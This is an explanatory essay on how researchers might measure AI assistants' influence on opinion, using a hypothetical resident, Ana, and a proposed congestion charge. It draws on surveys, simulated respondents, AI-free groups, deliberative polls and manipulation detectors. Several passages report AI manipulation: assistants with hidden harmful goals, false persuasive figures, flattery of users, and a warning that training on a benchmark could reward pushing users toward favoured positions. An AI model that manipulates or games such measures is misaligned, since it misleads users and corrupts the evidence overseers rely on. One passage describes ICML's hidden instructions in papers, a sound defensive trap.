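If no city without AI is left to compare with Ana's, researchers can try to construct a comparison by using records from before chatbots, simulating people without AI with a language model, or persuading real people to live without AI. The table shows which baseline each substitute comes closest to.

| Substitute | Nearest baseline | How it ages | What it could show about Ana's city |
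|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and tests from before late 2022 | Earlier-self | Within a few years for opinions, more slowly for skills | How far residents have moved since, from all causes together |
| Language models trained only on old text | Earlier-self, for the people who wrote the text | As fast as the text | Which arguments about road charges were common before chatbots |
| Simulated respondents | Non-user at best | Newer models learn from more AI-era text | Roughly how residents would answer a poll today |
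| Groups that go without AI | AI-withdrawn for former users, non-user for people who never start | Stays current, but members become less typical and cost more | How willing people manage without AI while the city uses it |

### Surveys from before chatbots

Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, hardly anyone discussed politics with a chatbot, although machine learning already ranked search results and social media posts. If Ana filled in a questionnaire in 2021, her answers give her earlier-self baseline, and a survey of her city from that year gives the city's. To estimate opinion in an AI-free society in 2026, researchers must also estimate how opinion would have changed since 2021 without AI.

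Suppose the city's surveys found that 30% of residents supported road charges in 2013, 34% in 2017 and 38% in 2021. In 2026, support is 52%.

- If opinion would have stayed at 38% without AI, the effect of AI is 14 points.
- If it would have kept rising by a point a year, no-AI support is 43% and the effect is 9 points.
- If the pandemic had put people off buses and turned the trend around, no-AI support might be 33% and the effect 19 points.

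The old surveys fit all three stories.

Trends in opinion are not very dependable, so continuing them is risky, even though it is the natural choice. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) traced values in 40 countries through the World Values Survey from about 1999 to 2023, such as the weight people gave to religion, obedience and tolerance. Ten countries moved in a clear, consistent direction, six reversed and four hardly moved. The data were not enough to determine the pattern in the other twenty. Views on a road toll presumably change faster than views on religion, so extending their trend in a straight line is even riskier.

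The city may also never have asked about a congestion charge, because nobody had proposed one. A researcher could then use old answers about parking fees and air pollution, and assume that people who disliked parking fees in 2021 would have disliked the charge. That assumption fails if AI has changed how people connect the charge with parking fees, for example by persuading them that the charge is fairer.

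Test results remain usable as a baseline for longer. Subtracting fractions is the same task in 2026 as in 2019, so a school could give its pupils a 2019 exam without AI and compare their marks with those of the pupils who sat it at the time. The difference would still include the effects of the pandemic and changes in teaching.

Old surveys are most useful for showing that something unusual has happened. If support for road charges had never moved by more than five points in five years and then rose by 14, the city would have reason to look for a new cause, and AI would be one candidate.

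### Language models that stop at a date

A newer way to use old records is to train a language model only on them. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one such model, Talkie, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it from scratch to predict the next token, using 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) from English books, newspapers, patents and court cases published before 1931. Software transcribed the scanned pages, and a filter removed documents containing phrases from later periods.

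Prompting a modern model costs less than training one from scratch. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives a prompt that tells the model to use only knowledge from before a certain year. But the model has still learned from later text. When it seems to predict events after that year, it may be recalling them, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913*.

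After this kind of training, a model can only continue a text, so it still has to learn to answer questions. Modern chat transcripts would bring in modern ideas, so Levine and colleagues made practice questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude, a modern model, to grade Talkie's answers, and they concede that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to 1930. A smaller version of Talkie wrote in listicles after this stage.

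Researchers can question such a model like any chatbot, or measure how unexpected it finds a sentence:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes.

Luo and colleagues used both methods on their own model, TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913, and on several others. Surprisal for descriptions of historical events began to rise around each model's cut-off, whereas it stayed fairly flat for a modern model. The old-text models performed poorly even on events from their own periods. Talkie correctly dated and explained 34.5% of the events before its cut-off, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2%. For events after the cut-off, no more than 0.9% of answers were correct, even with lenient marking.

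A few later facts did get into the models. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this answer to a long-running publication that the archive had dated by its first year. They warn that later social values could also leak in and would be harder to detect. A slightly too modern attitude is therefore more damaging to a baseline of beliefs than a wrong date, which is easy to notice.

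For Ana's city, the training text would have to stop in autumn 2022. Luo and colleagues mention existing families of models that come close, with a separate cut-off for every year from 2000 to 2024. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, explains that finance researchers use yearly cut-offs to keep hindsight out of their forecasts. A model with a 2021 cut-off could list the arguments about congestion charges that were common in print and online before chatbots. If the argument that persuaded Ana is missing from the list, it probably became common later, though the model may have failed to learn it.

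Such a list does not show what residents believed. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text came from books in Harvard Library's collections, and Luo and colleagues say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". A model meant to represent 2021 would also overrepresent people who write a lot.

The model also has no information about events after its training data ends. According to *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* from The Decoder, a technology news site, Talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and a 2026 full of steamships, railroads and penny novels. A researcher could describe the events of 2022 to 2026 to the 2021 model and ask how opinion would respond, but she would have to choose events that would also have happened without AI. If officials designed the charge with AI's help, describing their proposal would bring some of AI's influence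 back into the baseline, but the model can't assess the proposal without that description.

She could at least test the method on a period without chatbots. She could take a model whose training data ends in 2015, give it the main events of the next six years, and have it predict the results of a 2021 survey. If it did well on many questions, its prediction for 2026 would deserve some trust, provided that opinion without AI would have kept changing in the same way.

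### Simulated people

Some polling companies already sell survey answers generated by language models. They give a model a description, such as "a 52-year-old nurse in South Carolina who voted in 2024", and ask how she would answer. Other systems ask the model what percentage of a population would choose each option. These simulated respondents follow whatever patterns the model learned from text, unlike the simulated users in the recommender experiments of Carroll and colleagues, who followed equations that the researchers had written.

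Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how well this works by asking how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate result:

worth = V ÷ G,

where V is the average variance of a single person's answer and G is the simulator's average squared error. They tested sixteen models on 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training. They also tested population subgroups and repeated questions from a weekly US poll. The last column below converts each worth into the typical error it implies on a question that splits the public 60 to 40.

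| Source of the estimate | Worth in real people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest simulator | 7 | 19 points |
| Strongest simulator | 49 | 7 points |
| All sixteen combined | 50 | 7 points |
| Strongest simulator, for a subgroup | 27 | 9 points |
| The same, after seeing the real result for the whole population | 163 | 4 points |
| Real answers to the same question, typically 12 days older | 286 | 3 points |

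An average error of 7 points would be tolerable for planning a survey but is too large for detecting most effects of AI on opinion. Some questions also have much larger errors than the average. On an older set of 961 questions, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best simulator's squared error.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, are more pessimistic. They published their tests with Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Their most elaborate system gave 1,000 simulated Americans real demographic profiles from census data and estimated political views. It missed by about 2 points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, and by 12.8 points on awareness of a recent military operation in Venezuela. Its average error across 16 questions was 6.6 points.

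Errors were larger within subgroups, averaging 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the system pulled each party's supporters towards an even split. Using 5,000 simulated people instead of 500 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. An earlier, simpler version was tested on a question similar to Ana's, about whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. It put the wrong side in the lead, and almost none of its simulated people said they didn't know.

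Simulators might still help if they could supply an account of how opinion changes, which old surveys lack. Daryani and colleagues tested this with four current models. Given only a country, the models produced answers close to its recent values, but on average the answers best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Given both the country and the year, the models typically reproduced 45% to 68% of the change in the ten countries whose values had moved steadily. They reproduced a reversal in four of 24 attempts.

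### Asking an AI what people would think without AI

All these tests compared simulators with real people in the world as it is. A no-AI baseline needs the answers people would give in a world without AI, which no poll can collect. The simulators also learned about people largely from text and polls that AI may already have influenced.

In the earlier example of a city where 90% of residents use AI, non-users average 49 but would average 40 if nobody had AI. A simulator that perfectly imitates today's non-users gives 49, and a poll of real non-users would confirm that the simulator was accurate.

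The researcher could prompt a model to simulate a city where nobody has AI. The result might be 40, 49 or 58, and all three would fit the city's polls equally well. Using another company's model helps little, because the models share most of their errors. When the best simulator in Bang and colleagues' study was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

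Errors can also hide the influence researchers want to measure. Suppose Ana's assistant overstates the case for the charge and raises her support from 55 to 70. If her city uses the same underlying model to simulate her as a non-user, the simulation may overstate how attractive the charge is to people without AI and put her support at 65. The measured influence is then 5 points instead of 15.

Researchers normally correct a simulator's errors with real human answers. Bang and colleagues found that their strongest simulator went from being as informative as about 30 people to as informative as 54 when it was given half the results of the survey it was predicting. Results from other companies' polls that week raised the figure only to 31, so the simulator needed answers from the same survey. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that human answers can correct a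 simulator's average error but cannot supply information about individuals that is missing from its predictions. No human answers exist for an AI-free city in 2026, so researchers cannot correct even the average error.

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that replacing people's answers with AI-generated ones could disconnect opinion research from the people it studies. A simulated no-AI public lacks that connection from the start. Ana's city could reasonably use simulated residents to find confusing questions before a survey, or to supplement a small sample of real people. It should not subtract the simulated answers from real ones and treat the difference as the effect of AI.

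### People who agree to go without AI

Studying real people avoids this circularity. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large AI research conference, created an AI-free group among its peer reviewers. Reviewers in that group agreed to use no language models, while those in the other group could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the organisers used randomisation partly to compare the outcomes of the two policies.

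Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to give it up. Even so, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers in the no-AI group broke their promise not to use it, in 795 reviews. The organisers had hidden instructions in each paper telling language models to include two unusual phrases in the review. This catches only people who give a model the paper and copy out its answer, so the real number was probably higher. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, including those from the group that could use AI, so the share within the no-AI group was larger.

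Schools have gone further. New York City has stopped pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI for the 2026–27 school year, which affects nearly 600,000 children, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that Los Angeles banned AI on school devices for the same year, and that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium. In October, Frederick County voted 6–1 to restrict AI in all grades, weeks after introducing Google's Gemini, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026).

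These pupils are not an AI-free group yet. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that New York's teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and that the rules exempt assistive technology for pupils with disabilities. Pupils can also use chatbots at home, and Walker notes that Gemini can appear when they search on a school laptop. New York limited screen time in the same year, so a rise in reading scores could come from either policy. A district could learn more by randomly choosing which schools keep the ban for several years and keeping screen rules the same in every school.

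If the younger Ana, born in 2022, lived in New York, she would be in one of the youngest classes covered by the moratorium. A child who avoided AI from then on would provide a non-user baseline, which an adult who gives up AI cannot do. But the moratorium lasts one year, and the city expects its advisers' report in April 2027, before the moratorium ends.

The best recent example of an AI-free group of adults is in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paid experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Software blocked more than thirty assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations relative to the other group, and they met more people in person. Time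 spent working did not change significantly.

Some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues instead of AI. Those people may use AI themselves, so the baseline describes people who have stopped using AI in a society that still has it. The baseline also keeps changing after the break, since participants who had stopped for two weeks still reported using AI less two weeks after the break ended.

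### Who would volunteer, and at what price

Unlike respondents to an old survey, members of an AI-free group know about this year's bus fares and the current proposal. The group's weakness is self-selection. In the BBC's *The people refusing to use AI*, Florence Achery, who runs yoga retreats in London, objects to the energy that data centres use and finds AI soulless. People who avoid AI for environmental reasons probably like congestion charges more than their neighbours do, and in a simple comparison with the rest of the city, that difference would look like an effect of AI.

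Drawing lots among volunteers solves this for the volunteers, but it does not show how people who refuse to give up AI would think without it. That group may grow as AI becomes more useful. Paying more would bring some of them in. Paying a thousand people at Zhao and colleagues' rate would cost about $2.1 million a year, but the study excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week. METR's survey suggests a rate of 29% of salary for technical workers, which would cost $29 million a year for a thousand people earning $100,000 each.

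How much members of an AI-free group must give up depends on what counts as AI. In *Life goes on, sort of, without AI*, Jacobs (2025) tried to avoid both generative AI and machine learning for 48 hours, and ended up using a paper map and a landline phone. A group that lives like this for years will differ from its neighbours in much more than its use of chatbots. It is easier to recruit people to give up only chatbots, but they will still read text written by AI.

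Money doesn't solve the ethical problem of keeping a group AI-free. Doctors stop a trial early if the treatment is clearly saving lives, because they can't justify withholding it from the control group. If AI tutors or medical advice became that good, the same reasoning would apply to an AI-free group, especially to children, who did not choose to join. Walker reports that Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, already objects that sweeping bans could take useful tools from pupils who have special needs or are learning English.

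The Conversation article *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces* proposes a right to "AI-free sanctuaries" that would let people opt out of AI without economic or social drawbacks. That would remove one reason not to volunteer for an AI-free group. But if AI makes everyone else's work faster, someone has to pay to make up the difference for those who abstain, and the amount grows as AI becomes more useful.

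Ana's city could spread the burden by having each volunteer go without AI for one year and then replacing them. The city would learn how people manage after a year without AI, which is useful to know before an outage or a ban. But every new volunteer would already have used AI for years, so this would give the city an AI-withdrawn baseline. A non-user baseline would require some people to go without AI from childhood.

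## Standards for AI influence that do not need a no-AI baseline

If a city can't find enough people willing to live without AI, it could judge AI's influence by other standards. It could compare assistants with one another, or with a process that people already trust. It could check whether an assistant persuades people honestly, whatever they end up believing. Or it could ask whether people would endorse their new beliefs on reflection, and whether those beliefs are true. None of these methods requires anyone to describe a world without AI, though some end up relying on one.

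### Comparing AI systems with one another

Researchers can give everyone AI and randomly assign each person a system, or a setting of one system, as METR did in its pilot with a fixed programming task. They can then compare the groups' opinions even when no non-users are left. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments of this kind, which randomly varied which model people talked to, how developers had adapted it after its initial training, whether it had the participant's personal data, and which of eight rhetorical strategies it used.

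One person can also try several systems. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, checked four with one chatbot, and checked the other four with a chatbot of the opposite political leaning. The order of the chatbots was random, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either one.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, four models argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay, or against raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour. Some participants instead watched a campaign video about the fees, and a placebo group saw nothing political. The table shows how much higher support for the promoted position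 was than in the placebo group, in percentage points.

| Source of the arguments | For lower college fees | Against the higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 (estimated from an earlier study) |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on both issues. But if Chen and colleagues had compared the four models only with each other, the largest difference on college fees would have been 22.4 − 18.8 = 3.6 points. The results would not have shown that every model added at least 18.8 points.

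In general, suppose assistant A moves opinion by s + a points and assistant B by s + b, where s is the influence they share. The comparison gives

(s + a) − (s + b) = a − b,

so the shared influence cancels out, however large it is. A placebo group prevents this for a single conversation, and it will remain possible under universal use because it needs only ten minutes without a chatbot. It can't reveal what years of similar assistants have already done to everyone in the experiment.

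Comparing settings is still useful to a company that can change them. Averaged across the two issues, telling GPT-4.1 to persuade people with information cut its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the same instruction slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's effect. A company that tested only one of these models and assumed the other would respond the same way would have been wrong.

Researchers can expose more of the shared influence by adding a system that behaves very differently. Suppose Ana's city builds an assistant that gives only official figures about the congestion charge. Its users average 58 for support, while users of ordinary assistants average 70. The 12-point difference is real, but calling it "the influence of AI" treats the city's assistant as if it had no influence. The city would then be choosing an inaction policy, as the modellers did, and using a "neutral" assistant as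 its no-AI baseline.

### Comparing AI with a deliberative poll

A trusted process can serve as the standard instead of another AI system. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then survey the same people again.

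People who disagree about congestion charges might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. The standard's main attraction is that nobody has to decide in advance which opinion an assistant should encourage.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who each rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. Three quarters of the participants then discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for an average of about ten minutes. The researchers gave the models almost no instructions because they wanted to measure ordinary behaviour, not deliberate persuasion. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

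About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction, both on US policy (p = 0.02) and on rules for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). These p-values measure the strength of the evidence for an association, not how closely the chatbots matched the polls.

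The remaining quarter of participants, the control group, talked to a model about travel. This controlled for the possibility that merely using a chatbot might have changed people's opinions, since six of the twelve topics concerned chatbots. The control group's changes in opinion showed no clear association with the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). But the group was only a third as large as the other group, so chance could more easily have hidden a weak association.

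The chatbots did not reproduce another effect of the polls, which is that deliberation tends to bring people closer together.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions on US policy (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The small increase in the party gap could easily be chance (p = 0.71). The spread of opinions grew by more than chance would explain, but this growth did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.07). The AI conversations therefore failed to reduce polarisation, but there is only weak evidence that they increased it. Hewitt and colleagues think the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. In a deliberative poll, Ana might have had to defend the charge to the neighbour who drives a van for a living.

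The six models had almost indistinguishable effects on opinion, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, call this encouraging. But a comparison between models can miss influence they share. Ranking these six against one another would have revealed almost no influence, even though many users said they had changed their minds.

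#### The AI-free years in the benchmark

Kroner Dale and colleagues describe their standard as a counterfactual, under which an AI system should influence a user roughly as a deliberative poll on the same topic would have. This is much more definite than "without AI" because it specifies what replaces the conversation with the AI, and organisers can hold the poll.

But the polls took place when people used little AI. About 60% of the poll participants deliberated in 2019 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Comparing a chatbot's influence with the influence of these deliberations therefore partly means comparing it with how people changed their minds before chatbots. The benchmark still relies partly on a no-AI baseline from the past, although nobody in the new experiment had to go without AI.

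The existing deliberative polls will go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues excluded issues such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of their other questions to need new polls soon. By 2030, participants in a new poll may have used AI assistants for years, and the organisers may draft the briefing materials with one. Whether such polls could still serve as a standard depends on why people trust them. Balanced materials and discussion with people who disagree would still be valuable, but the polls could no longer show how people deliberate without AI.

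A new poll could even detect an influence that all assistants share. Suppose assistants have exaggerated the benefits of congestion charges for years, raising average support in Ana's city from 45 to 60. When the poll's organisers give people correct figures, support falls to 52, while another conversation with an assistant leaves it at 60. The city then has a reason to investigate. But if the experts and briefing materials use the assistants' exaggerated figures, support also stays at 60 after the poll, and the poll misses the influence.

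#### Why matching the polls should not be a training target

Kroner Dale and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the polls as closely as possible. They consider a zero or negative association a cause for concern, but they do not consider a perfect one ideal. Another random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently, and a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a poll with faulty or one-sided arguments.

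Training on the benchmark would make that second problem worse. A model rewarded for matching the polls could learn that deliberating citizens came to favour a proposal and then push users towards it with whatever arguments worked. Its score would improve without any deliberation. An assistant could also lose points for being better than the poll, for example by telling users about a study the citizens of 2019 could not have read.

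Testing every new model on people would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users and recruit real ones only when a simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation against experiments first. But a simulator with the same errors as the tested model could still miss the cases that most need a human experiment.

### Judging how the AI persuaded someone

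A further approach is to examine what the assistant did, regardless of how far Ana's opinion moved. The relevant questions are whether it told her anything false, whether it disclosed that somebody was paying it to promote the charge, and whether it gave her reasons she could check or exploited her fear or loneliness. Some of these questions can be answered from her transcript, and others from the company's records of how it trained and instructed the assistant.

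A standard for AI influence has to require more than true statements, because true statements can mislead. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but the implication that your flight is dangerous is false. They think manipulation probably requires hidden influence. If you know that someone is trying to influence you and you accept it, they are persuading you rather than manipulating you.

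Hidden influence is hard to measure by asking people whether they noticed any, because the question may prompt them to say yes. They can also be wrong about how a system works, as its designers sometimes are. Many researchers therefore have an AI model search transcripts for manipulative tactics.

#### Detectors that did not track belief change

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether such detectors can predict how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or helpful, such as pointing out cheaper options. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

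The researchers then scored the transcripts with the prompts from four earlier detection methods, producing nine scores per conversation. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the belief change, at just 0.137. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found in their flip-card study that more frequent manipulation did not reliably change more minds.

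This would be a serious problem if the detectors were meant to measure influence, but even a perfect detector of dishonesty could have zero correlation with belief change. Suppose an assistant lies in a hundred conversations and is honest in another hundred, and beliefs move by ten points on average in both groups. A detector that correctly identified every lie would not help predict how far people moved. Shen and colleagues also treat detecting manipulation and predicting belief change as different tasks.

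A process standard can treat a lie as wrong even if Ana sees through it, as the law does with attempted fraud. The finding counts against using a low manipulation score as evidence that an assistant has little effect on people, but not against the standard itself. It also leaves open how well the detectors identify manipulation. Researchers could test this by checking whether the scores separate assistants with hidden harmful goals from the rest. GPT-4o both held the conversations and scored them, so another judge might have noticed tactics that it missed.

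Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each person's final belief from the transcript and the initial rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at about 0.4, but GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14 points on average, which is too inaccurate to judge how any one person's belief changed.

#### Where the baseline returns

Checking whether a figure was false doesn't require a no-AI baseline, but determining whether the assistant harmed Ana may well require one. The same is true of the AI Act's test of whether a technique appreciably impaired her ability to decide, because an ability can be impaired only relative to some normal level. If years of AI use have left most people unable to check a city budget, a regulator could treat that as normal and find no impairment, or could compare people's abilities with what they would have been without AI.

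A process standard can also miss the combined effect of many conversations, even when each one meets the standard. Suppose that assistants truthfully tell a million people in a city that congestion charges make buses faster, but seldom mention people on low wages who have to drive. No conversation contains a lie or exploits a weakness, but people across the city hear more about faster buses than about low-paid drivers. To detect this imbalance, someone would have to compare the arguments the assistants present with a balanced set, such as the briefing materials from a deliberative poll.

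### What people would endorse on reflection

Users can also judge their own changes of mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. Their answers would not depend on what they would have believed without AI, but would depend heavily on when they are asked.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant for ones that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed value judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Yet some people who had sent messages that the AI wrote for them later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". So Ana's approval at the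 end of an evening is weak evidence that she would approve a month later.

#### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a more ambitious version of this standard as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is A but his "volition" is B, the box he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this to what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together".

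He describes three ways such an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, "spread" is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict one another. If Ana would drop an argument as soon as she learned that its key figure was wrong, the distance is short. If we try to predict what the younger Ana would think after another century of moral growth, the distance and spread could both be enormous. Yudkowsky wants his AI to stop when the result becomes too chaotic, instead of guessing.

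The phrase about growing up together brings back the no-AI baseline. The process has to include other people and the ideas they exchange, because Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate what a person would decide alone in a padded cell. Someone must then decide whether those people use AI. If they do, AI influences the standard used to judge its influence, and if they don't, the standard depends on what a society without AI would be like, which is uncertain.

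For everyday life, Yudkowsky recommends the more modest standard that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. For Ana, this means showing her the correct figures and the best objections, then accepting her answer.

#### Legitimate changes of values

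Ana's values may change along with her beliefs, which makes it unclear which Ana should judge. She may have cared mostly about convenience before those evenings and mostly about clean air after them. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises this problem with the decision to become a parent. If having a child would change what you value, should you decide by your present values or your later ones? Requiring approval from every version of Ana resembles the test of unambiguous desirability, which often permits little except doing nothing.

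The researcher Nora Ammann avoids choosing between the two versions by judging how the change came about. In her series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For example, coming to love jazz by choosing to go to concerts is a legitimate change, but coming to love it through a cult's psychological pressure is not. On Ammann's provisional account, legitimacy depends largely on whether the person directs the process and can slow it, stop it or change its course.

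The AI's influence on Ana does well by this test, since she started the conversations, argued back and could have stopped at any time. An assistant that hid good arguments from her to protect her original dislike of the charge would do badly, even though her opinion would not have changed. The younger Ana is a harder case, because as a child she could not have chosen her AI tutor or known what to change about it. The same is true of children and their schools, so this does not show that her values are illegitimate.

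#### When reflection also uses AI

People will increasingly use AI to reflect, too. Suppose Ana asks her assistant for the best case against the charge before she makes up her mind. If the assistant overlooks the same group of low-paid drivers as before, her reflection will confirm her first opinion without testing it. Asking a rival assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Bang and colleagues' study of simulated survey answers, different models usually erred in the same direction.

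The city could require her to reflect without AI, but that would still be an AI-withdrawn baseline. She might also reflect less well, because she would have less information and is out of practice at reading a budget.

A better remedy is to include evidence whose errors do not depend on the assistant's, such as published traffic figures from a city with a charge. Ana could also ask her van-driving neighbour what the charge would cost him, since he knows what he pays for fuel even if he has also talked to a chatbot.

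### Whether beliefs are accurate and open to correction

The city can check whether factual beliefs are true without asking about endorsement. If Ana thinks the charge in another city made buses 10% faster, researchers can compare her answer with the bus records. They do not need to know what she would have believed without AI.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars may understand her situation as well as before.

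Sharma and colleagues measured the potential of conversations to distort a user's view of reality, because they usually could not see what users went on to believe or do. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations in their data had severe potential for such distortion. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks of all kinds became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, though a change in which users gave ratings could explain some of the increase.

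Blaming AI for an inaccurate belief brings back the need for a no-AI baseline. Sharma and colleagues call an interaction disempowering if it "moves" a user towards inaccuracy or inauthenticity, which raises the question of how accurate or authentic she would otherwise have been. For one conversation, her belief just beforehand is a reasonable starting point. For years of conversations, her belief before they began is only an earlier-self baseline, which the younger Ana lacks. Researchers can show that she is wrong about buses without showing that AI caused the error.

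An accurate belief can also be fragile or stubborn, so it is worth testing whether people respond to evidence. Researchers could show some people a sound study that contradicts their belief and others a worthless one, and calculate

openness = average change after sound evidence − average change after worthless evidence.

Suppose people are 80% confident that congestion charges make buses faster. If a sound study against this claim lowers their confidence by 40 points and a worthless one lowers it by 5, their openness score is the difference, 35. People whose confidence drops by 40 points in both cases are gullible and score zero, as do people whose confidence never changes. Someone must decide which evidence is sound and may rely on AI to do it, but bus records and repeated measurements make that decision easier to check.

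### Where the standards disagree about Ana

In the earlier case, Ana's assistant exaggerated how much congestion charges reduce asthma, but the argument about faster buses had already convinced her. Suppose the city had also held a deliberative poll before officials drafted the proposal, and average support for a charge rose from 45 to 52. The standards then lead to different conclusions.

| Standard | What the city finds | Verdict on the assistant's influence |
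|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a rival assistant | The rival would have left Ana at 68 instead of 70. | Nothing unusual |
| Comparison with the poll | The assistant's users also became more favourable, but drivers and non-drivers moved further apart, unlike in the poll. | Right direction, with a reason for concern |
| How it persuaded her | It gave her a false figure about asthma. | Unacceptable |
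| Endorsement on reflection | She still supports the charge after learning the correct figure, because of the buses. | Acceptable |
| Accuracy and openness | Her belief about asthma was false, but she corrected it when she saw the evidence. | A mistake that she could put right |

More data would not remove these disagreements, because each standard tests something different. A regulator who wants to stop companies from giving voters false figures should use the process standard, which provides grounds to act even though the false figure did not change Ana's vote. Ana is more likely to care that she still endorses her decision. A city choosing between two assistants needs to know how they differ, but a two-point difference is no evidence that either is harmless.

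The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose an honest assistant tells users about a new study in which a similar charge failed to reduce traffic, and they turn against the proposal. The assistant passes the process and accuracy standards, but it moves opinion in the opposite direction from the older poll. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating such cases individually, since the AI may have given people better information than the poll did.

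For the younger Ana, who votes in 2050, the city could still compare assistants and hold a new poll. It could not realistically review every conversation since her childhood, and she would probably use AI to reflect on what she believes. Checking her factual beliefs would be easier, since it takes only her present answers and reliable records. But the city could not use those records to settle whether the charge is fair to people on low wages, the question the older Ana spent most of her evenings arguing about.
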